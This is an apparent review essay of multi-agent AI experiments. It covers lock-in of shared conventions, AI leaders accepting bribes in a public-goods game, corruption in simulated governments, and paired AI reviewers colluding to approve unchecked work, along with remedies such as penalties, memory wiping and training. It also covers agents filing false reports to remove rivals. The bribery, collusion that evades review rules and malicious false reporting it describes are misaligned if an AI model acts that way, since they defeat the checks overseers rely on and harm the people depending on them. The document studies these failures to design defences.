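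Small groups could settle on either word, depending on who happened to meet whom early on, but large groups that settled always chose the same one. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, one word won in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and all groups of 1,000. The size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups could also settle on a word that their agents did not prefer at the start. For one pair, Llama agents individually preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

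Large populations can still become locked in despite this regularity. The groups all started with empty memories. In a preprint of the same study, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) calculated whether a large population that already agreed on a word would return to it after a small disturbance. For 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, it would do so whichever word it had agreed on. In those cases, a large population that already agreed on the less favoured word would keep using it, although no large population would settle on that word if it started with empty memories. An operator who tests only populations with empty memories would therefore miss this second stable state.

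Flint argues in a statement from City St George's, the London university where the study was done, that there is no reason to think collusion or deception is immune to such effects. The warning is reasonable, but the game rewarded agreement and had no rule to break. In one direct check from the coding experiments, with an empty record and no failing colleagues, 0 of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven and 2 of 159 in teams of 256. Telling agents they belonged to a large team did not make them cheat, though a larger team might still contain more agents who cheat first and whom others then copy.

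Abandoning a shared habit can also be much harder than adopting it. In *Indirect tipping*, a later study of word games, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated what share of committed agents it would take to move a large population from one word to another. In populations running on a DeepSeek model, 3% was enough for one switch, but the switch back took more than 63%. Some switches were impossible with any share of committed agents. Laboratory experiments with people had put the threshold at about 25%, but no single figure fits these AI populations.

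Switching to an intermediate word first sometimes made a difficult switch easier, or an impossible one possible. This resembles Acemoglu and Jackson's series of small legal changes, in which each step prepares the way for the next. But fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate word required less total commitment than the direct switch.

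## Experiments on AI agents that monitor and punish

An agent can cheat on a programming test without power over anyone, but it can take a bribe only if it has a power that somebody will pay it to misuse. Baltaji and Varshney gave AI agents such a power in their version of the bribery game, which they ran 4,320 times with one player as leader throughout each game.

### What a bribe bought

Each point in the common pool returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to each of the five players, depending on the game. A player who contributed all 10 points got only 3 to 7 of them back, so a player gained 3 to 7 points a round by free riding, unless the leader fined them more than that. The group earned 50 points a round if nobody contributed, and 75 to 175 if everyone contributed everything. The leader lost no points by fining players, but the fined points disappeared from the game.

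In a third of the games, players could not pay one another. In the other two thirds they could, and half of those games included a scripted player who contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own earnings. Some leaders had no other goal, some also had to maximise the group's earnings, and some had both goals but had to put the group first if the two conflicted.

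The table shows how GPT-5.6 Luna leaders treated players who contributed nothing, in games without the scripted player or any public record.

| Leader's goal | Average fine if the free rider offered no payment | Average fine if it offered one |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings only | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Under leaders who cared only about their own earnings, free riders who offered nothing lost more in fines than they could gain by free riding, while those who offered a payment usually made a net gain. This comparison is rough because the averages combine games with different returns and fining limits. Even a one-point bribe was associated with a lower average fine from these leaders, which fell from 6.5 to 1.2 in one set of games with the scripted player and from 4.1 to 0.3 in another.

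The last row is the clearest evidence of corruption. Leaders there had an explicit duty to the group, unlike those in the first row, and still favoured players who offered to pay them. A wish to spare the group the cost of fines would explain low fines for everyone, but not lower fines for those who offered payments. However, players chose whether to offer payments, so those who did may have differed from the others in some way that also affected their fines.

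Players responded to what the leader did. Players who free rode, offered the leader a payment and escaped a fine did so again in the next round 75% to 83% of the time. After the leader refused an offer, players raised their contributions by 1.2 to 2.9 points on average. Allowing payments reduced the earnings of Luna groups by 5.5% to 8.4%.

### Fines that made groups poorer

Bribes were rare in Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, but when payments became possible, leaders who cared only about their own earnings imposed 26% more in fines. Contributions fell by 16% and group earnings by 11.5%. The leaders gained nothing from the extra fines, so this looks like poor judgement.

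Telling leaders to put the group first did not reliably raise earnings. When payments were impossible, Haiku groups earned about 83 points a round under leaders told to look after themselves, but only 66 under leaders told to put the group first. Members of the latter groups contributed about 2 points out of 10. Luna groups earned slightly more under leaders told to put the group first, 97 points compared with 92.

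AI agents also used fines poorly in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which compared them with people in a ten-round, four-player game. Letting players fine one another raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but AI agents' contributions fell slightly, regardless of model size.

### When disclosure helped

In half of their games, Baltaji and Varshney showed all players a record of earlier rounds that listed everyone's contributions, the offers to the leader, the leader's response to each, and the fines. The table shows how this changed group earnings when payments were possible.

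| Model and leader's goal | No scripted player | With the scripted player |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings only | −7.3% | −15.2% |
| Luna, own and group earnings | No clear change | −12.4% |
| Luna, group first | No clear change | No clear change |
| Haiku, own earnings only | No clear change | −4.5% |
| Haiku, own and group earnings | No clear change | −6.1% |
| Haiku, group first | +9.1% | −8.6% |

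Disclosure clearly helped in only one of the 12 cases, where very low contributions rose from 1.9 to 2.8 points. It did harm when it also revealed bribes, but seeing only one another's contributions and fines probably did not harm Luna groups, since those that could not make payments earned 1% to 6% more with disclosure than without it.

With the scripted player present, disclosure made the other Luna players' offers 9 to 16 times as large, though they still averaged about half a point a round or less. They could see in the record that one player contributed nothing, offered one point and was treated leniently, so they may have learned that bribery worked. Haiku players did not start bribing, but they contributed less in two of the three kinds of group, perhaps because they could see that another player was contributing nothing.

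The other players' reactions to the free rider often lowered group earnings more than its own missing contributions did. Under disclosure, when leaders had both goals, adding the scripted free rider reduced Luna groups' earnings by 25.5%. About 9 percentage points of that loss came from its missing contributions, and the rest came from changes in the other players' behavior.

Players could not use what they learned to dismiss or fine a corrupt leader. This limit cannot fully explain why disclosure failed, because people in the original game had the same limit and full transparency usually helped them. But the original game changed leaders every round and hid players' names, so the two versions of disclosure are not equivalent.

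### Refusing an improper offer

AI agents responded very differently to inducements in Wang's *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026). Agents running on nine models estimated figures, such as a company's warranty costs, for a human auditor. The auditor's boss or the client's finance chief then disputed the estimate without offering evidence. In some trials, this person also hinted at a promotion or a job for the auditor.

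The agents moved their estimates in the requested direction in 52 of 1,484 trials with such a hint, compared with 194 of 1,484 trials where an irrelevant sentence replaced the hint. When the hint came from the client, the agents referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials. The models included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, a newer model than the one in the bribery game.

Auditing has written rules against such inducements, Wang did not tell the agents to maximise their earnings, and the benefit would have gone to the auditor, not the agent. Any of these differences could explain why the inducement failed. The experiment shows that current models can recognise an improper offer, so the Luna leaders may have been lenient in large part because they were told to earn as much as possible.

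### Simulated governments

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude from simulations of governments that institutional structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt in nearly every run. The table gives the share of runs with at least one core offence, such as bribery, embezzlement or fraud. Each figure comes from 8 to 12 runs.

| Model | "Communist" template | "Socialist" template | "US federal" template |
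|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The conclusion holds for the first two models. Averaged over both, the best and worst templates differ by 36 percentage points, while the models differ by 26. Across all six models, however, the models differ more than the templates, by about 77 points compared with 17. GPT-5 mini's 30% comes from so few runs that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

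The templates differed in size as well as in their checks and balances. The federal one had 28 institutions and the communist one 21, so the federal government had more agents that could commit an offence. Removing the political labels for GPT-5 mini led to broadly similar failures, which suggests that the labels alone did not cause them.

Qwen3.5 4B was corrupt in every run under every template. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru attribute this to its capability, but that is hard to believe because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much more capable than this small open model and had the lowest corruption rates. It seems at least as likely that Qwen3.5 4B was corrupt because it interpreted the rules less accurately or had less training to follow them.

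In a sample of 200 transcript segments, human raters agreed with 82% of the AI judge's findings of corruption, and the judge caught 74% of the cases the raters identified. The researchers infer that their corruption rates are slightly too low. But a single flagged segment could mark a whole run as corrupt, and runs averaged about 150 segments, so even rare false alarms could make the rates too high. The paper says that light safeguards reduced the risk in some settings, but lists the planned tests of individual safeguards as not yet run.

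### Elections and private deals

Voters might be able to remove a corrupt leader. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five AI agents that elected a manager every five rounds. The manager could fine or reward the others, and candidates could send private messages to voters.

Paying the manager a salary encouraged private deals. When the manager had no salary, only agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered them, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). With a salary of five tokens a round, these rates rose to 24 and 26, and agents running on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models began offering deals too. GPT-4o agents never did. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

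Many of these deals may not have been corrupt. They include a candidate's promise to reward players who cooperate, which is part of a manager's job, and an offer to contribute 10 tokens if the recipient does the same. The smaller changes could also be noise, because results varied widely between batches. With no manager and no messages, Gemini agents contributed something 96% of the time in one batch and 55.5% in another under the same rules.

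Elections rarely replaced the manager. Groups running on a single model kept their first elected manager in all 27 later elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Challengers split the opposition vote, so incumbents could win without a majority. But many of these groups were already cooperating almost fully and had little reason to replace their manager.

Elections may still improve how leaders behave. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidates proposed policies for managing a shared resource, and voters chose between them in every cycle. Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare scores by 55.4%. The simulation did not focus on bribery, so it is unclear whether voters would have voted out a leader who took bribes.

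### Assuming that someone else will check

Checks can also fail when nobody gains from the failure. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

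A team of nine agents, one manager and eight coders, usually wrote programs that were less safe than those written by one agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and no more than 5 for the remaining two.

The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to others. Team members were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the missed cases they found. These differences statistically account for 84% of the gap, although the researchers did not vary them directly.

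Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work.

The remedy worked less well for a program that recommended news articles and was meant to avoid misinformation. Naming a safety lead made almost no difference there on its own, but combining it with the written specification closed about two-thirds of the gap. All the agents ran on Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

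This failure can look from the outside like the two coding agents that approve each other's work unread. Harsher penalties might deter those two, but an agent that treats checking as another agent's job needs a clear assignment. Naming a safety lead also creates a target for bribes. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that risk, because their agents all worked towards a shared goal.

### Telling corruption from poor judgement

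An operator can test a monitor for corruption by comparing how it treats agents that behave identically, except that some offer it a payment or favour. Luna leaders fail this test. Haiku leaders who had to consider the group mostly pass, since they tended to fine the rare briber more heavily. However, they could still make a group poorer through badly judged fines. Removing the payment channel would address bribery but not badly judged fines.

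Abuse of power can also be shortsighted. In Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents drew on a shared resource that doubled each round up to a limit. With GPT-5, groups of equals always made the resource last all 12 rounds. In other groups, one agent, the "king", could take whatever the others left, though nobody had entrusted it with the resource. There the resource lasted fewer than four rounds on average, and all four agents together earned about 185 points, less than the 231 that a single member of an equal group earned on average. The king therefore also earned less than an average member of an equal group.

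*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses "corrupted" more loosely, to describe models that became free riders in a game. In each round, agents chose whether to join a group that could impose fines.

### Why short games say little about lock-in

Luna leaders were lenient towards players who paid bribes, even in groups with no history of corruption. This suggests that the model and its instructions made bribery profitable from the start, so the problem was bad incentives rather than lock-in. The spread of bribery under disclosure does look self-reinforcing, since players offered more when they could see that bribes worked. But the scripted player never left, so it is unclear whether the others would have kept offering bribes without it.

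Players contributed more as soon as a leader refused their bribes, so a leader that always refused might end corruption in a group within a few rounds. Testing this would require replacing the leader partway through a game while keeping the same members and their memories.

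## Experiments on ending collusion between AI agents

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that were supposed to check each other's work but had begun to approve it without checking. Partway through a game, Cahyono replaced one agent and let the other keep its memory. In other runs, Cahyono stopped the reward that had led to the collusion, penalised the collusion, erased memories, or made it possible to follow the rule that the agents were breaking. This study is the closest that experiments on AI agents have come to testing lock-in.

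### Two agents that check each other

The game comes from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026) by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug. The agents then exchange messages, and each approves or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to approve only if it has received the complete log of its partner's tool use. But a log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and an agent can send only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives. An agent that follows the rule therefore has to reject every time.

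The feedback discourages agents from obeying the rule. An agent earns 10 points when its partner reaches the right verdict on its work, and another 10 when its own verdict matches the true quality of the partner's work. Because the partner's work is usually correct, an agent that obeys the rule is told, episode after episode, that its verdict was wrong.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 93.6% of runs across ten models, both agents approved without the log in at least one episode. On one set of task sequences, mutual approval ranged from 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate on its own tasks, but its pairs colluded in 82% of episodes.

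After each episode, agents wrote a private note about what they had learned. All 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents and 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first approved without a log. Among Qwen3.6 agents that had been rejecting, 64% approved in the episode after such a note, compared with 11% after other notes.

These agents abuse an entrusted power, the power to approve, in return for points. But an agent usually gains by approving, whatever its partner's verdict, because the points for its own verdict depend on whether the partner's work is correct, not on whether the partner approves in return. So bad incentives cause the abuse while the reward lasts.

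### How large a penalty would have to be

An operator might punish agents for approving work that turns out to be faulty. Luo and colleagues calculated how large this penalty would have to be. Let *p* be the share of work that is correct. A right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 point, and approving faulty work costs a further λ points. An agent that has not seen the log can expect

- *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ) points if it approves, and
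- (1 − *p*) − *p* points if it rejects.

Approving yields a higher payoff when *p* is greater than (2 + λ)/(4 + λ), so λ must exceed (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*) to deter it.

| Share of work that is correct | Extra penalty needed to deter blind approval |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The agents that Luo and colleagues studied did about 87% of their tasks correctly, so the extra penalty would have to be more than 11 times the reward for a right verdict. As agents improve, faulty work becomes rarer and an agent that approves blindly is less likely to be penalized, so the penalty must keep growing to have the same effect.

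A penalty for breaking the rule doesn't have this problem. If every approval without a log costs *F* points, whether or not the work is faulty, blind approval earns 2*p* − 1 − *F* on average and rejection earns 1 − 2*p*. Rejection therefore earns more when *F* exceeds 4*p* − 2, which is 1.48 points when 87% of work is correct and never more than 2. But the operator needs an outside audit to check whether the log arrived, and if the audit catches only one violation in ten, the penalty must be ten times as large.

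### Stopping the reward or adding a penalty

Cahyono used a shorter version of the game with only code-checking tasks and two short messages per agent in each episode. Pairs played for reward until both agents had approved in the same episode twice. Cahyono then saved the agents' memories and resumed each pair from that point under different conditions, using 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows the share of the next four or five episodes in which both agents approved.

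| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded in 150 episodes per model. Stopping the reward therefore did not return the colluding pairs to how they would have behaved if they had never received it. Even for GPT-6 Luna, where collusion fell to 56%, only 8 of the 15 pairs colluded less after the notice than they had with the reward.

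The penalty punished the violation itself, since it applied to every approval without a log, but it was barely large enough to make rejection the better choice. If 87% of work is correct, blind approval earns 8.7 points on average before the penalty and loses 1.3 after it, while rejection earns 1.3. When the work was correct, as it typically was, an agent got zero for its verdict whether it rejected the work or approved it and paid the penalty. Agents therefore had little chance to notice in four episodes that rejecting was slightly better. The audit message, which named the violation, reduced collusion in all 15 GPT-6 Luna pairs, but most pairs running on the other two models behaved as before.

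Penalties that applied from the start have worked better in market games. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that could raise their profits by dividing a market between them. A system that detected and punished this reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban alone did not reliably reduce it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) measured prices on a scale from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the monopoly level. When agents had instructions that had led to high prices, a warning lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.24, and a penalty the agents did not know about lowered it to 0.08. Each average covers only seven runs.

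If agents can become locked into collusion, collusion should be easier to prevent than to stop. These results fit that prediction but cannot establish it, because the experiments differed in their games and penalties as well as their timing.

### Replacing one agent

In another set of runs, Cahyono wiped one agent's memory, which in effect gave the other colluder a new partner. When the reward stopped at the same time, no pair colluded again. But the remaining colluder still approved without a log in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini, while the wiped agent never did. An operator who looked only for mutual approval would miss that one of the two reviewers was still approving work it had not properly checked.

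When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. The table compares pairs that kept one colluder with pairs of new agents. "Colluded again" means both agents approved in at least two of the next five episodes.

| Model | Colluded again, one agent new | Colluded again, both new | Newcomer's approval rate beside a colluder | Approval rate when both are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 13% | 40% | 31% |
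| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87% | 27% | 49% | 22% |

Keeping one colluder alongside a newcomer made collusion return faster in two of the three models, but the colluder didn't necessarily influence the newcomer. Collusion required both agents to approve, and one already did, so it could return faster even if the newcomer was no more willing to approve. Gemini was the only model in which the colluder clearly made the newcomer more willing. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer ran on a different model.

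By contrast, simpler pricing programs, which learn entirely by trial and error, collude much less when their partners change. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) gave new partners to programs that had learned to collude, and coordination fell by 80%. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) attributes a similar collapse to the programs having learned habits that suited only the rival they trained with. Cahyono's agents had learned a more general lesson, that a summary is good enough evidence, which they could apply to any partner.

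Mixing different kinds of agent may help to prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), two identical language-model agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. Pairing one with a trial-and-error program cut this to between 2% and 8%. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Replacing half of a colluding population with a different-sized version of the same model may therefore do little to reduce collusion.

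### Erasing memories

Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every pair. Removing only part of the memory ended it much less reliably, as the table shows. The figures are again the share of episodes in which both agents approved.

| Removed from both memories | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
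| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reasons for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |

No single part of the memory accounted for collusion in all three models. Deleting the suspicious messages would have stopped GPT-6 Luna from colluding but would not have affected DeepSeek.

Cahyono also tested letting old memories expire in five pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents. When agents remembered only their last two episodes, collusion ended as soon as the reward did. When they remembered five, collusion faded after the reward stopped, and no agent approved from the fifth episode onwards. Six to ten episodes after the reward stopped, pairs with full memories still colluded in 72% of episodes. Remembering recent unrewarded collusion was therefore not enough to keep the agents colluding; they had to remember being rewarded for it.

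Erasing agents' memories also erases anything useful they have learned, and it ends collusion only temporarily if colluding is still rewarded. In all 15 runs with new DeepSeek pairs, collusion returned within five episodes.

### Making the rule possible to follow

The most effective remedy was to remove the reason for breaking the rule. Cahyono lifted the limit on message length, told the agents they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work for three episodes. The colluders started checking properly at once, without a penalty or a monitor. The agent checking the work approved none of 45 faulty pieces with GPT-6 Luna, none with DeepSeek and two with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories approved none.

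Other trials with GPT-6 Luna also suggest that the agents were working around an impossible rule and had not become generally dishonest. When an auditor asked colluding agents whether the complete log had arrived, they answered truthfully in all 60 cases, although their partner lost 10 points as a result. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for approval as a favour, the agents approved wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

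Repairing the channel reduces the need for collusion, just as a faster licensing office reduces the need for drivers to pay bribes to avoid a year-long wait. It would do less to stop a monitor that takes payments because it wants the money. The agents' truthful answers are encouraging for operators, because simply asking agents what evidence they had would have exposed this collusion.

### How close this comes to lock-in

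Cahyono's pairs come close to passing the test for lock-in. Once the reward stopped, pairs that had been rewarded for colluding kept colluding in most episodes, while pairs with no such history never colluded. Both groups had the same models, tasks and impossible rule. The difference lasted for at least ten episodes in the GPT-6 Luna pairs that Cahyono followed that long.

However, these pairs were not in a high-corruption equilibrium. After the reward stopped, neither agent had anything to lose by rejecting, and colluders kept approving work even when paired with a newcomer that rejected theirs. The habit came mostly from each agent's own memory, not from what it expected of its partner. The partner still had some influence, since colluders approved less often with an honest newcomer than with their old partner. The rate was 73% instead of 88% for GPT-6 Luna and 56% instead of 100% for Gemini,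 but hardly differed for DeepSeek.

Unlike a high-corruption equilibrium, a habit of colluding can be broken one agent at a time by erasing each agent's memory, as long as collusion is no longer rewarded.

The results come from pairs of agents on one kind of task, and Cahyono selected pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, which may be the least likely to stop. In a small trial with GPT-6 Luna on database searches, collusion continued when the reward stopped without notice, but telling the agents that it had stopped nearly ended the collusion, with mutual approval in 1 of 25 episodes. The rule was also impossible to follow, so agents may have treated it as a formality. They might behave differently under a rule that is tedious but possible to follow.

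Adding agents to a group could increase or reduce collusion. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model a quiz whose rules prohibited sharing answers, and the average collusion rate rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128. But in Keppo and colleagues' study of pricing agents, five sellers kept prices only 3% above the competitive level. One seller can spoil a price agreement by undercutting the others, whereas a copy taking the quiz can get an answer if just one other copy posts it where it looks. Agents that can choose their reviewers are in a similar position to the quiz takers, because they need only one lenient reviewer.

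### Training agents to insist on evidence

Luo and colleagues trained the agents instead of changing the agents' surroundings. They used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. During training, the agents received the same misleading feedback as before, but it did not affect their training score. An agent with the complete log scored 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An agent without the complete log scored 0 for rejecting the work and −1 for approving it, even if the work turned out to be correct.

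Under this scoring, when there is no log, rejecting always scores higher than approving, however reliable the partner is. Judging a log correctly scores higher still, so agents don't learn to reject everything. This is similar to paying the Gujarat auditors for accurate readings.

Luo and colleagues trained the model on 192 games of six episodes each, then tested it on new tasks over ten episodes. Both agents approved without a log in 1.0% of episodes, down from 65.0% before training. They succeeded at their own tasks 86.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% before. In games where the channel could carry the log, they approved 92% of the time once it had arrived, the same rate as untrained agents.

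The agents' ordinary work needed training too. Luo and colleagues tried scoring only the messages, verdicts and notes, and not the agents' own tasks. After a third of the full training, these agents completed 81% of their tasks, compared with 87% for agents whose tasks were also scored, and colluded three times as often.

After training, agents were still told that their rejections were wrong, but they responded with a note loosening the rule 32% of the time, down from 78%. After writing such a note, they approved without a log in the next episode 9% of the time, down from 72%.

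When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent still approved without a log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. The partner did so in 69.0%, slightly less than the 72.5% for two untrained agents. Training one agent therefore prevented most mutual approval but barely changed its partner's behavior. If an operator could train only half the reviewers in a population, the other half would probably remain unreliable.

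The agents began all these games with empty memories, so the results show that training can prevent collusion, not that it can end collusion already under way. The training score also depends on a program that checks whether the log arrived by comparing texts. Many duties have no such test. For example, it is much harder to check that a reviewer read a file carefully than that the reviewer received it.

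### Spreading cooperation from a few agents

An honest partner had little or no effect on some of these agents, but none of the honest partners had been trained to persuade. For *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to argue for cooperation and placed them among ordinary ones. Two teams of five played ten rounds, and in each round, each team discussed whether to cooperate and then voted. If both teams cooperated, each gained 3 points, and if both defected, each lost 3. If only one defected, it gained 6 and the other lost 6. The stakes were higher in three of the rounds.

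Teams of ordinary Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one member with a trained "seed" agent raised this to 62.2%, and a team of only seeds cooperated in 95.6%. Most of the single seed's effect came from its arguments. When it could announce its vote but not give reasons, the team cooperated in only 38% of rounds.

Some of the improvement lasted after the seeds left. Hsing and colleagues waited until teams were cooperating steadily and then replaced the seeds with ordinary agents. Cooperation fell from 93% to 64% in teams that had contained one seed, and from 100% to 83% in teams that had contained three. It fell least when the game was about something like sharing vaccines, where the case for cooperation is easy to reconstruct, and more steeply in an abstract version. The remaining members could still see the result of the previous round, so they may have kept cooperating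 because of that result rather than because their views had lastingly changed.

Seeds had less effect when agents dealt in private. In a simulation of 100 agents that traded in pairs, ordinary agents completed about 35% of their trades with one another when there were no seeds. This rate did not improve when seeds made up 20% or 40% of the population. When they made up 50%, trade among ordinary agents recovered late in the simulation, with 55% of trades succeeding compared with 18% without seeds. The share of seeds needed to change a population therefore depends on how the agents communicate, as well as on the model and the behaviour. A seed can persuade everyone at once in a team meeting, but only one partner at a time when trading. Bribes usually change hands in private, so the trading result is probably the better guide to corruption, although none of these agents had an entrusted power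 to abuse.

The method can also reduce cooperation. Hsing and colleagues trained a seed to argue for defection and placed it among ordinary agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

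## Reputation and reporting systems for AI agents

Among the 90 agents that trade favours, honest agents keep corruption down by reporting it, and every report is true. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when agents can also lie about each other.

### Reports used against competitors

Ye and Steinhardt built three simulated settings. In one, marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and simulated users picked the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake whose stock could collapse. Each setting had rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising policies. Agents could report each other for breaking the rules, and a single report removed the accused agent from the 15-round game.

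Half the agents were set up to behave badly. The researchers trained some of them on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the games. They prompted others to win at all costs, and in some of those prompts they also suggested using reports to get rid of rivals.

In the marketing and chatbot games, the agents trained on bad advice filed a much larger share of false reports than good agents did, though nobody had taught them to. One marketing agent planned to report a rival because the rival's post about a speaker might draw customers away. The reporting system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

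In the fishing game, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders. Overfishing threatens everybody's catch, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. A marketing agent, by contrast, gains from any rival's removal, even an innocent one's. Agents prompted to win at all costs did not distinguish offenders from innocent agents, and their false reports removed most of the lake's fishing fleet within three rounds.

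### Weighing reports by who files them

Ye and Steinhardt then tried to make the system harder to abuse. They first had a small language model check each report, and removed the accused agent only if the model confirmed a violation. This stopped many false reports, but a liar whose report failed could file another in the next round. They next removed any agent whose report failed the check, which deterred liars but punished an honest mistake as severely as repeated lying.

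Their third system gave each agent a reliability score. An agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones scores

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*),

so a new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused, and the system runs a check only when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can trigger a check alone. An agent with four rejected reports scores 2/7, so three agents with that record would have to accuse the same target.

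A dishonest agent can get around this by mixing false reports with true ones. The final system therefore counts an agent's first rejected report as three, its second as six, its third as nine, and so on. The table shows how many confirmed reports an agent needs to keep its score at 2/3.

| Rejected reports | All count equally | Each rejection counts as three | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
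| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |
| 100 | 200 | 600 | 30,300 |

Ye and Steinhardt compared the systems by how much faster each removed rule-breakers than it removed rule-followers. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and a score of 2 means that rule-breakers were removed at roughly twice the rate of rule-followers. The table gives the results for agents trained on bad advice and for agents explicitly told to misuse reports.

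| System | Marketing, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishing, trained | Marketing, told | Chatbots, told | Fishing, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Also remove failed reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
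| Scores with escalating penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Ye and Steinhardt tested 12 combinations of setting and bad agent, and the escalating penalty ranked first or second in 11 of them. They report that their best system removed about half as many good agents as the original rule when both removed the same share of bad agents. Removing failed reporters worked best against agents that lied constantly, because their frequent lies made them easy to detect. But it did worse than chance in one chatbot game, since good agents also make mistakes.

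None of this would help much in a population that is already corrupt. The reliability score counts only the reports an agent files, so two agents that agree never to report each other keep their scores intact. If all agents make that agreement, there are no reports to check. One possible remedy, which Ye and Steinhardt suggest for future work, is to require agents to review a randomly chosen colleague every few rounds as a condition of staying.

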